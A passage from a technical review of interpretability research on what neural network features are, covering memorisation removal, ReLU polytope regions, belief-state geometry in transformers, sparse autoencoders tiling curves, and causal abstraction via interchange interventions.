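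Given the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorised, the original model produced the next 48 correctly for 99.9% of the passages. After the curvature edit, it did so for 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, the edit reduced exact recitation from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method, which trains on examples of the text to be forgotten, reduced recitation of the quotations only to 60%, so the curvature edit worked better on memorised text that neither method had targeted.

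The edit did not spare everything else. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The effect on other tasks varied widely:

| Task | Accuracy kept, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
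| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for naming companies' chief executives but hardly changed for naming countries' largest cities. The losses in arithmetic are harder to interpret. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open, because their method finds weights that matter to few inputs and can't easily distinguish a rarely used algorithm from a memory.

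Other ways of removing memorised text have a similar problem. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing about 61% of the attention heads in GPT-2-XL cut the number of sequences it could recite from 5,590 to 315. Perplexity on Wikipedia text improved, though the researchers had used Wikipedia text to choose the heads. Removing heads at random sometimes reduced recitation further, but it badly damaged the model's general ability to predict language, which recitation depends on. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that neurons identified for one memorised text may also serve other purposes.

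Rare memories may separate more cleanly than common ones. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, compared memorised sequences that appear more than five times in the training data with rarer ones. Learning from other data kept partly overwriting the common sequences, which explains why they needed repetition. The rare sequences were stored in directions that other training hardly affected, as one would expect of datapoint features, although the study covered only 32 sequences of each type per model. It is still unclear where memories are stored, because lower layers were the most involved in this study, whereas Merullo and colleagues got their best results in a language model by editing layers 23 to 25.

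Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the curvature idea on image classifiers small enough that each layer's curvature could be calculated exactly. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to 50,000 ordinary photographs. Keeping only the 45 or so most curved directions in the first layer preserved nearly all the accuracy on photographs, but the network then gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their assigned labels. In the last layer, the same method didn't separate the noise images from the photographs at all.

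When they instead gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels, the separation across the whole network was clear if they measured curvature on correctly labelled photographs only, but broke down if they included the mislabelled ones. This limits the method's use for finding unknown memories, because someone first has to know which examples to leave out.

The most direct test for datapoint features is to delete one example from the network. Bernstein and colleagues calculated which directions in the weights mattered most to a single image and removed up to nine of them. The results for mislabelled photographs were close to what we would expect from datapoint features. After the deletion, the network gave the targeted photograph its true label more often than the false one it had memorised, while its accuracy on the false labels across all the mislabelled photographs stayed at 99.8%. Noise images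 were harder to delete individually. Removing nine directions for one of them reduced accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%.

That result doesn't show that the network lacked datapoint features for the noise images. In the clock arrangement, each of the twelve examples has its own direction, but all twelve directions lie in the same two dimensions. Deleting the direction of the three o'clock example would also make the one o'clock and eleven o'clock examples indistinguishable, because they differ only along that direction.

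## Features as classes of inputs treated alike

With more data, the toy network that memorised examples began to store related examples together in clusters, each a small class of inputs. On the second account of features, networks in general do this, sorting inputs into classes and processing every member of a class the same way.

### Classes and variables

An equivalence relation is a rule for deciding which inputs count as the same. Every input must be equivalent to itself. If x is equivalent to y, then y must be equivalent to x. If x is equivalent to y and y to z, then x must be equivalent to z. Any rule that meets these conditions partitions the inputs into classes, with every input in exactly one class.

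"Treated alike" defines a partition of the inputs only once we specify the level of detail. Two images might be equivalent because the network gives them the same label, because they activate the same neurons, or because they produce identical numbers in some layer. Producing similar activations is not an equivalence relation, because small differences can add up. A model might barely distinguish a line of 40 characters from one of 41, or 41 from 42, and so on up to 60, yet easily distinguish 40 from 60. Grouping inputs into classes by similarity therefore requires choosing where one class ends and the next begins.

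Every variable f produces a partition, because we can group inputs by its value:

x is equivalent to y if and only if f(x) = f(y)

In the example of the eggs and cubes, colour and shape each give two classes, and together they give the four object types. Conversely, numbering the types from 1 to 4 gives a single variable with four values. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) remark in *Computational Mechanics* that it makes little difference whether a function returns a class or its label.

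So the grouping alone can't show whether a network uses classes or variables. The two accounts differ in how they divide the description into parts. Ten independent yes-or-no properties define 1,024 classes, so a description by properties has ten entries and a description by classes has 1,024. The shorter description explains the computation only if later layers use the properties separately, as in the example where subtracting 2u turns a regg into a blegg. If later layers have a separate rule for each class, the ten properties describe the grouping correctly but not what the network does with it. Only the description by properties extends to combinations that never appeared in training, as with the red cube.

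### The exact regions of a ReLU network

In a network with ReLU neurons, the weights directly determine one partition of the input space. Each neuron is either on and passes its value forward, or off and outputs zero. The boundary between these two states is flat, so it is a line for two-dimensional inputs and a plane for three-dimensional ones. Together, the boundaries divide the input space into regions called polytopes.

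Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) set out the equations in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*. Each region has a binary code, with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every one that is off. Within a region, the neurons that are off contribute nothing, so we can replace their weights with zeros, which leaves a linear map plus a constant.

Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

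h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), output = h₁ + h₂

The boundaries are the two diagonals of the plane, and they produce four regions:

| Code | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | zero or more | zero or more | 2x₁ | (3, 1) gives 6 |
| 10 | zero or more | negative | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 3) gives 4 |
| 01 | negative | zero or more | x₁ − x₂ | (1, −3) gives 4 |
| 00 | negative | negative | 0 | (−3, 1) gives 0 |

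Inputs in the same region share a rule but can have different outputs. The inputs (3, 1) and (5, 1) are in the same region but give 6 and 10. The inputs (1, 3) and (1, −3) both give 4 but are in different regions. Grouping inputs by region therefore gives a different partition from grouping them by output. The four regions are also the four combinations of two on-off variables, which shows again that classes and variables are interchangeable.

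Each further layer divides the regions again, and its boundaries bend wherever they cross a boundary from an earlier layer. Xu and colleagues trained a network with layers of 10 and 5 neurons on points in a square. The first layer cut the square into 20 regions, and the second increased the number to 41.

### Do the regions follow meaning?

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed these regions as an alternative to directions, partly because the effect of a direction can depend on scale. When they lengthened a hidden activation for an image of a cougar in InceptionV1 without changing its direction, the network classified the image as a cheetah. Lengthening an activation would not change the predicted class in a purely linear network, but in a ReLU network it can move the activation into a different region.

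They first predicted that a direction with several meanings would overlap with several regions, each with one meaning. They then clustered activations from InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 small, and most clusters had a single recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal, DNA sequences or an emotional state. Clustering the binary codes also produced groups with single meanings. This mildly surprised them because the codes leave out how strongly each neuron is active.

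This is weak evidence for preferring regions to directions. The researchers also extracted 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2 small, and most of these had single meanings too. In any reasonably smooth network, nearby activations usually have similar effects, so small clusters would tend to have single meanings even if their exact boundaries were unimportant.

They also predicted that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes. For each pair of images, they counted the neurons that were on for one image and off for the other. They divided this count by the distance between the two activations, because more boundaries would lie between activations that are further apart anyway. The density was higher for pairs from different classes than for pairs from the same class, and the difference was small but statistically clear. It grew in later layers and did not appear in an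 untrained network.

The evidence for a final prediction was weaker. If boundaries mark the limits within which a direction keeps its meaning, the predicted class should change where boundaries are dense. The boundaries were densest about halfway between an activation and zero. But the class also changed when the researchers made activations much longer, even though this crossed few boundaries.

### Too many regions to list

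The main objection to using regions is that there can be too many of them. The 20 neurons in one of Xu and colleagues' networks have over a million possible codes, but they produced only 91 regions because the inputs were points in a square, which 20 lines can cut into at most 211 pieces. This limit doesn't apply to layers in a language model. A layer with at least as many inputs as neurons can produce every possible code, and 512 neurons have about 10¹⁵⁴ of them. Almost every input would then have its own region, so a list of regions would be no shorter than a list of inputs.

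Black and colleagues reply that researchers can group the regions. Two regions that share a boundary differ in the state of one neuron, so their linear maps are usually similar unless that neuron has unusually large weights. On this view, a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar maps, and researchers can find such groups by counting the digits in which two regions' codes differ.

Grouping makes the partition usable but no longer exact. Researchers have to choose how many digits may differ, and the count treats a neuron that hardly affects the output the same as one that determines it. Black and colleagues were unsure whether the approach was worth its drawbacks. They had not found a way to break the groups down into features that people could understand independently. For example, a group of regions for red cubes has no separate part for "red".

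### Histories with the same future

Computational mechanics, a theory of the structure needed for prediction, gives a way to partition the inputs of networks that predict sequences without an arbitrary cut. Shalizi and Crutchfield put two histories in the same class if each possible future is as probable after one as after the other. They call these classes causal states, and prove that knowing the causal state is as useful for prediction as knowing the whole history. Any other partition that predicts equally well divides the causal states further, apart from differences that have probability zero, so none needs less memory.

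Suppose a process repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random binary digit, and someone who starts reading at an unknown point sees either "01" or "10". In both cases, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But after "01", a random digit comes next, followed by a 0, so the next two digits must be 00 or 10. After "10", they could be 01, 10 or 11. Causal states group histories by their predictions for futures of every length, so these two histories belong to different states even though the prediction for the next digit is the same.

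If we know the hidden process, we can describe what a reader knows as a list of probabilities, called a belief state. After "01", the reader is certain that the random digit is next. After "10", the reader gives a probability of ½ to being just before the fixed 0 and ½ to being just before the fixed 1. When a new symbol x arrives, the belief state η changes to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

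where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of producing x while moving from one hidden state to another. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn this arrangement. They trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states, whose belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They then fitted a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional final activations to the belief states. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted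 map sent everything to the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't automatically produce a fractal.

A second process produced two random digits followed by a digit that depended on whether they matched. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between belief states, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-digit predictions. The network therefore distinguished histories that gave the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for later ones. No single layer contained the full arrangement of belief states, which the researchers found only when they combined the activations of all layers.

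These experiments show which histories the transformers distinguished, but not how the transformers updated their belief states. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes part of this process. After the attention step, activations from the first type of process form a different fractal, because attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens, with less weight on distant ones. The expected belief states appear only in the final layer. A partition that correctly describes the end of a computation can therefore be wrong about the intermediate steps.

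### One large state or several small ones

Causal states determine which histories belong to the same class, but not how a network should arrange the classes. When the classes form a fractal, there are infinitely many of them, so they can't all be listed, but two coordinates identify any point in the triangle. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) develops a mathematical method for splitting causal states into the states of smaller, connected parts.

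*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether networks do such splitting. The experiment ran five hidden processes side by side and combined their outputs into one of 432 tokens. A token's number did not reveal that it had five parts. Each process's state was described by three numbers. A network could track one joint state with 3⁵ = 243 numbers, which vary in 242 dimensions because their sum is fixed, or it could track each process separately in two dimensions, for a total of ten. When the processes are independent, both arrangements contain the same information and define the same classes of histories.

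The networks learned the separate arrangement. About ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activations, compared with 135 for the joint arrangement, and each process had its own subspace at right angles to the others. A network with 480 dimensions, which had ample room for the joint state, gave similar results. On modified data, where the separate arrangement lost some information, the networks still learned it first and added dimensions later in training.

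In the example of the eggs and cubes, this is the choice between a flat square, which represents two variables, and a tetrahedron, which represents four unrelated types. The networks in these experiments learned the equivalent of the square even when a higher-dimensional arrangement would have predicted better. The result supports treating features as variables rather than as an undivided list of classes, at least for small transformers and artificial data.

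There is much less evidence from large language models. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for triangles and tetrahedra of belief states in Gemma-2-9B and found 13 candidate groups of SAE latents. A group can form one of these shapes just because each latent covers a different part of it, so Levinson tested whether an activation's position in the shape predicted the next token better than the best single latent did. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one version of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

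Only one of the five groups also had a positive score when Levinson tried to steer the model by moving activations between corners. That group seemed to track grammatical person, such as "I" or "they". Its steering score was 0.42, not far above the 0.36 of the best random group. Its advantage in prediction also disappeared in the interior of the triangle, where real mixtures of beliefs should matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

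### Counting characters in a line

For a continuous quantity, the obvious classes are ranges of values. The most detailed example so far is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a maximum line width, such as emails and computer code. To do this, the model has to compare the number of characters remaining in the line with the length of the next word, but its input is a list of tokens that aren't labelled with their lengths.

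In a sparse dictionary similar to an SAE, with 10 million latents, ten latents responded to the number of characters so far in the current line. One, for example, was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges became wider as the count increased, and two or three latents were usually active at once. Because the ranges overlap, they do not strictly partition the character counts.

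When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a continuous, twisting curve rather than ten separate groups. Six dimensions contained 95% of the curve's variance. The ten dictionary vectors lay along the curve, and adding the two or three active ones in the right proportions reproduced it closely, with slight kinks near the vectors. The latents "tile" the curve, meaning that each covers one stretch and together they cover the whole.

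A curve through several dimensions can separate 150 different counts while keeping the activations at similar lengths. A straight line would be simpler, but either the activations for high counts would have to be very long or neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish reliably. A linear probe did still predict the count well, with an R² of 0.985.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve by removing the six dimensions from an early layer. Predictions became much worse only where the next token should have been a line break. They also took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for other counts. Making this change in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

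The model represents the maximum line width on a similar curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore respond when the line is almost full. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can. Later, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

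The same mechanism is harder to describe in ranges. With ten ranges for the count and, say, ten for the width, we would have to list the effects of 100 pairs, whereas a rotation is one rule for all of them. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra difficulty a "complexity tax". They still needed the latents to find the curve. Their first attempts with probes had failed, partly because they didn't know which quantities the model kept separate.

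### Why sparse autoencoders cut up curves

Suppose a layer stores a quantity as a point on a circle of radius 1. An SAE could rebuild every point exactly with four dictionary vectors, pointing up, down, left and right. A point halfway between two neighbouring vectors needs 0.71 of each, so the active latents add up to 1.41. With ten evenly spaced vectors, the SAE can still rebuild every point from the two nearest ones, but the largest sum falls to 1.05. An SAE with spare latents can therefore reduce its sparsity penalty by dividing the circle more finely, even though the circle lies in only two dimensions.

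Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish several ways a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a curve or surface. In "capture", a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole shape, and the group has no more latents than the number of dimensions the shape occupies. In "shattering", different latents cover different parts of the shape with almost no overlap. "Dilution" is in between, with many partly redundant latents active at each point. On artificial data with 48 known shapes, including spheres and Möbius strips, SAEs came closest to capture when about four latents were active on each input. They shattered the shapes when fewer were active and diluted them when more were.

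On the language model Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs of five designs generally diluted the curves, using many more latents than a curve had dimensions. Some latents also did not cover a continuous range of a curve. For calendar years, some latents responded to the decade, while others responded to the final digit and so became active again every ten years.

It is unclear how far the cuts depend on the SAE. Bhalla and colleagues point out that many tilings can represent the same curve equally well, which could explain why SAEs trained from different initial weights often learn different latents. But Gurnee and colleagues found very similar ranges for the character count in dictionaries of different sizes, although some latents split according to line width. They suspect that the start of the line fixes where the ranges begin. A circle, such as the one representing the days of the week, has no start, so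 its tilings may be less stable.

### When ranges mislead and when they suffice

When each latent covers only a range of a quantity, it can be hard to see that several latents belong to the same quantity. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of this work by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of two latents at opposite ends of a temperature curve, one with a label about cold weather and the other with a label about extreme heat. Someone reading the labels separately could easily take them for unrelated topics. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up to the character-counting study, reports that automatic labels for latents often miss their role in counting.

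Bhalla and colleagues suggest grouping latents by which tend to be active together and which exclude each other. In their tests, this grouped the latents for colours, days and temperatures better than comparing the directions of the latents' dictionary vectors did. The method is unreliable when a latent responds to several things, so they regard it as a workaround.

Interventions on single latents are also misleading. In the circle with ten vectors, suppose an activation lies exactly on one vector and a researcher adds the next one at full strength. The result points only halfway between them, and its length is 1.9 instead of 1. Because it no longer lies on the circle, later layers may respond in ways unrelated to the intended value. To move along the circle, the researcher would have to reduce the first latent while increasing the second. Bhalla and colleagues instead moved activations gradually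 from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

Some quantities that seem continuous may be a few separate classes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* proposes a test for days of the week. If a model's representation of midnight on Tuesday lies between those of Tuesday and Wednesday, this is evidence for one continuous feature. If no representations lie between those of the days, treating the days as seven separate classes loses little information.

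A range is also enough when later layers treat all its values the same way. If a line has 60 or 80 characters remaining, almost any word will fit, so "plenty of room" is a useful class for predicting line breaks. Near the end of the line, the class has to be much narrower, because a six-letter word fits into seven characters but not five. A range of the current character count, such as 45 to 65, isn't enough by itself, however narrow it is. A line of 50 characters has plenty of room if the maximum is 80 and none if the maximum is 50, so the model's prediction depends on the difference between the current count and the maximum.

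## Features as causal intermediate variables

The number of characters remaining in a line is a quantity that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes and then uses to predict line breaks. On the third account, features are quantities of this kind. Calling a variable V a feature in this sense involves three claims:

- A proposed algorithm computes V from the input and then uses V to compute the output.
- Some part of the network's activation encodes V.
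- Changing that part changes the network's output in the same way that changing V changes the algorithm's output.

### Reading a variable and using it

A probe that predicts V accurately shows that the activation encodes V, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and one of its layers has four neurons with the values x + y, x, y and z. The next layer adds only the last three. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first neuron, but changing that neuron has no effect on the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network in which a probe recovers the sum of two inputs although no later step uses it.

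This also happens in trained networks. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that models encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require, and that a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how much a property matters for behaviour. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an activation that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. Earlier layers may encode something else that affects both the activation and the refusal, in which case changing the activation might not affect whether the model refuses.

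Researchers' wording often blurs this distinction. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take about half as stronger than the evidence for them. Some papers, for example, described probing results with verbs that suggest a causal role. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

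### Swapping in a value from another input

To test whether a network uses V, researchers can replace the part that encodes it with the same part from a run on another input. This is an interchange intervention. The input that supplies the new value is the source, and the input that receives it is the base. Suppose that a network adds x + y + z, and that the proposed algorithm first computes V = x + y and then V + z. The test has three steps:

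1. Run the network on the source, (4, 5, 6), and record the part of the activation that should encode V. Here V is 9.
2. Run the network on the base, (1, 2, 3), where V is 3 and the normal output is 6.
3. Replace the base's V with the recorded one, and let the rest of the network run.

The algorithm now adds V = 9 to z = 3, so it predicts an output of 12. If the network gives 6, it doesn't use this part of the activation. If it gives 15, the part probably carries the whole sum.

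An output of 12 is still ambiguous, because each number in the source is 3 higher than in the base. Swapping any two of them adds 6. A less regular source, such as (4, 6, 10), separates the possibilities:

| What the swapped part carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 16 |
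| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |

Causal abstraction is the relation between a network and an algorithm that these swaps test. The definition treats both as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. An intervention overrides one of these rules and sets the variable to a chosen value. An alignment assigns each of the algorithm's variables to a separate part of the network, together with a function τ that translates the part's values into the variable's values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input and every intervention that the alignment covers,

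τ(the network's state after the intervention) = the algorithm's state after the translated intervention

For the algorithm to be a causal abstraction of the network, intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's variables has to give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory, which also covers methods such as steering a model by editing its activations. Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

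Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this test on GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers, x, y and z, each between 1 and 10. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately. By layer 11, only swapping the whole sum worked. In between, swapping x + y was more accurate than swapping the sum of either other pair, but it still failed in some cases. No layer behaved as if the network always added x and y first.

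The whole sum passed every swap at every layer, even where the network had not yet added anything. This success is trivial, because if the swapped part carries everything that affects the output, the network will give the source input's answer no matter how it computes that answer. A perfect score is therefore little evidence of how the network works when the proposed variable is just the output.

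### Finding the part to swap

The part that encodes V need not be a group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, with any positive number meaning "true"

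The network is right on all four possible inputs. Suppose we guess that h₁ encodes the first input, and we replace its value on (0, 1) with its value on (1, 1). The algorithm then has two true inputs and predicts "true", but the network's output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false".

The guess fails because the first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each input affects both neurons. If we rotate the activation back by 20 degrees, its two coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first coordinate and reapplying the rotation gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The output is now 0.08, so the network gives the predicted answer.

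In larger networks, researchers don't know the rotation and have to learn it. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, keeps the network's weights fixed and starts with an arbitrary rotation. For each pair of inputs, it rotates both activations, copies a chosen number of coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back and runs the remaining layers. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation so that the output moves closer to the algorithm's prediction. The swap itself is

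h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

where P keeps only the component inside the learned subspace. In the example of the eggs and cubes, subtracting 2u from a regg is the same as swapping in the colour coordinate of a blegg. Researchers have to choose the number of coordinates in advance, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns it and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

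Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network that receives four objects and decides whether the first pair and the second pair have the same relation. For example, (A, A, B, B) is true because both pairs match, while (A, B, C, C) is false because only one does. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, which record whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches. Swaps in the first layer were 100% accurate with a learned rotation, but only 60% accurate with the best groups of neurons that a direct search found.

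They then looked for the first object's identity inside the subspace for "the first pair matches". Swaps there were no more accurate than chance, so the subspace seemed to encode the relation without the objects. A similar check on the language model BERT gave the opposite result. The proposed variable was whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car", and its swaps were also 100% accurate. But the researchers could split its subspace into separate representations of the two words with about 97% accuracy. Copying both words from the source also copies the relation between them, so the swaps succeeded even though the subspace stored the words rather than the relation.

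### What happens if the map can be any function

A rotation is a simple map between activations and variables, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require simplicity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, argue that without such a restriction the definition becomes almost empty. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The map between activations and variables may be any invertible function, however complicated.
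2. Every input produces a different activation in each layer. The map can therefore work out the input from the activation and compute any variable from it, whether or not the network does.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it. After a swap, the map can therefore choose an activation that leads to the predicted output.
4. So there is a map that makes every swap succeed, regardless of the steps the network takes.

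In the adding network, for example, the map could translate "V = 9 and z = 3" into the activation for the input (4, 5, 3). The network would then output 12 even if it normally added y and z first.

The theorem needs three other conditions. The inputs must be countable, though there can be infinitely many, as with texts. The network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps, and it must solve the task. Under these conditions, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of any such network, for swaps that use values from real inputs.

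The conditions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly give every input a different activation, if we ignore rounding. They acknowledge that some outputs may be unreachable in theory, but report that language models seem able to produce them all in practice.

To see whether such maps can be learned, they repeated the experiment with pairs of objects. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With a small invertible neural network as the map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the network represents the variables. This map even reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

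The researchers then had Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the bag to" with the right name. The algorithm's single variable was the order of the names. With the complex map, the swaps were perfectly accurate even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

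By contrast, the accuracy of rotations in the largest model rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues consider this intuitive support for linear maps, but say they can't justify the intuition formally.

### Restricting the map and testing on new inputs

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. Later layers can easily read a variable that an earlier layer encodes linearly, so a linear map is more likely to match what the network does. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also requires that its linear maps not lengthen any vector. But allowing only linear maps would miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly. Researchers have found such variables in small recurrent networks, although Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of none in a pretrained large language model when they wrote *How Causal Abstraction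 Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025).

Linear maps can also find structure that isn't there. Geiger and colleagues searched for rotations in networks that had random weights and performed at chance. The search did not make swaps more accurate in small networks, but it did in networks with far more neurons than inputs. Sutter and colleagues found that swaps made with linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the network itself was on the task. Researchers therefore need to run the same search on an untrained network before they interpret a high score.

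Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work elsewhere. But the value of the test depends on how the new inputs differ from the training inputs. Sutter and colleagues' complex maps worked on new examples similar to their training examples, but accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences were all new. The maps had evidently learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for their order.

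Geiger, Harding and Icard accept much of the objection but distinguish implementing an algorithm from being explained by it. Suppose a circuit decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (both match or neither does). It computes whether the first pair matches, and separately computes the final answer from all four objects. It never computes whether the second pair matches, but a map can recover this by comparing the two results, which agree only when the second pair matches. The map therefore gives full control over both variables of the original algorithm, although changing "the first pair matches" on its own also requires replacing the rule for the final answer.

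They think this is enough to say that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. To be a good explanation of the circuit, the algorithm should also predict what happens on new inputs. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces using a general variable for sameness, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. If the child can't, that would suggest that the variable covers only shapes and faces. They cite research in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

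This reply gives researchers a practical test, but it weakens the idea that causal abstraction alone identifies a network's features. Whether a variable counts as a feature also depends on which maps researchers allow and which new inputs they care about.

### Activations that no real input produces

An intervention can give misleading results even when the map is simple. An interchange intervention takes each value from a real input, but the combined activation may be one that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about such activations.

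Suppose the adding network handles numbers from 1 to 10 and has a layer with separate neurons for V = x + y, x and z. Replacing V on the input (1, 2, 3) with its value on (10, 9, 6) gives V = 19 while x is still 1. This implies that y is 18, which no real input allows. Suppose the next layer includes the neuron ReLU(V − x − 10). On real inputs, V − x equals y, which is never more than 10, so the neuron is always zero. After the swap, its value is 8. If the network adds this to V + z, the output is 30 instead of the predicted 22. A researcher might conclude that the network doesn't use V, even though it uses V on every real input.

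A swap could also cause the opposite mistake. If it activates a normally inactive pathway that happens to produce the predicted output, a part with no normal role would pass the test. Researchers can avoid both mistakes in the adding network by making only swaps that leave V − x between 1 and 10, but it is much harder to know which combinations are realistic in a language model.

Other parts of the network may also react to the intervention. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers remove attention heads from a language model, later components partly compensate. They compare this with zebra finches, which stop singing immediately when researchers temporarily silence one brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. The size of an effect therefore shows that a component matters under that intervention, but not what it computes.

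### Several variables can pass the same test

Even if every swap is realistic and succeeds, the variable may not be unique. Consider a layer that holds x, y and z in three separate neurons, and a next layer that adds all three at once. Swapping along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) still changes the output exactly as it would if the network added x and y first. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 6, 10), the activation becomes (4.5, 5.5, 3), and the output is 13, which is the source's x + y plus the base's z. Similar directions work for x + z and y + z, so three incompatible accounts of the order of addition all reach 100% accuracy with linear maps.

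The problem extends beyond toy examples. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for the finding that many algorithms can align with the same network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable.

If the layer in the adding network had already combined x and y into a single number, nobody could swap x alone. But x, y and z each pass the swap test separately, so x + y isn't the smallest unit that the network uses there. The same reasoning showed that BERT's apparent entailment variable was two stored words.

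### Telling a variable from a partition

A partition of the inputs into classes can make the same predictions as a variable on every swap that researchers have tried. If x, y and z are whole numbers from 1 to 10, x + y has 19 possible values and z has 10. A list of the 190 combinations, with an output for each, therefore includes "x + y = 9 and z = 3" with the output 12. As with colour and shape, evidence for a variable has to show that later layers use x + y and z separately.

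Researchers could get this evidence by learning the rotation from only some combinations, such as swaps where V is at most 12, and then testing it on larger values. If V is a quantity along a direction, the same rotation should still work, and moving the activation one unit further should add 1 to the output whatever z is. There would be no reason to expect this if V were a list of classes. The unseen red cube was a similar test, but there the researchers predicted an activation rather than the effect of an intervention.

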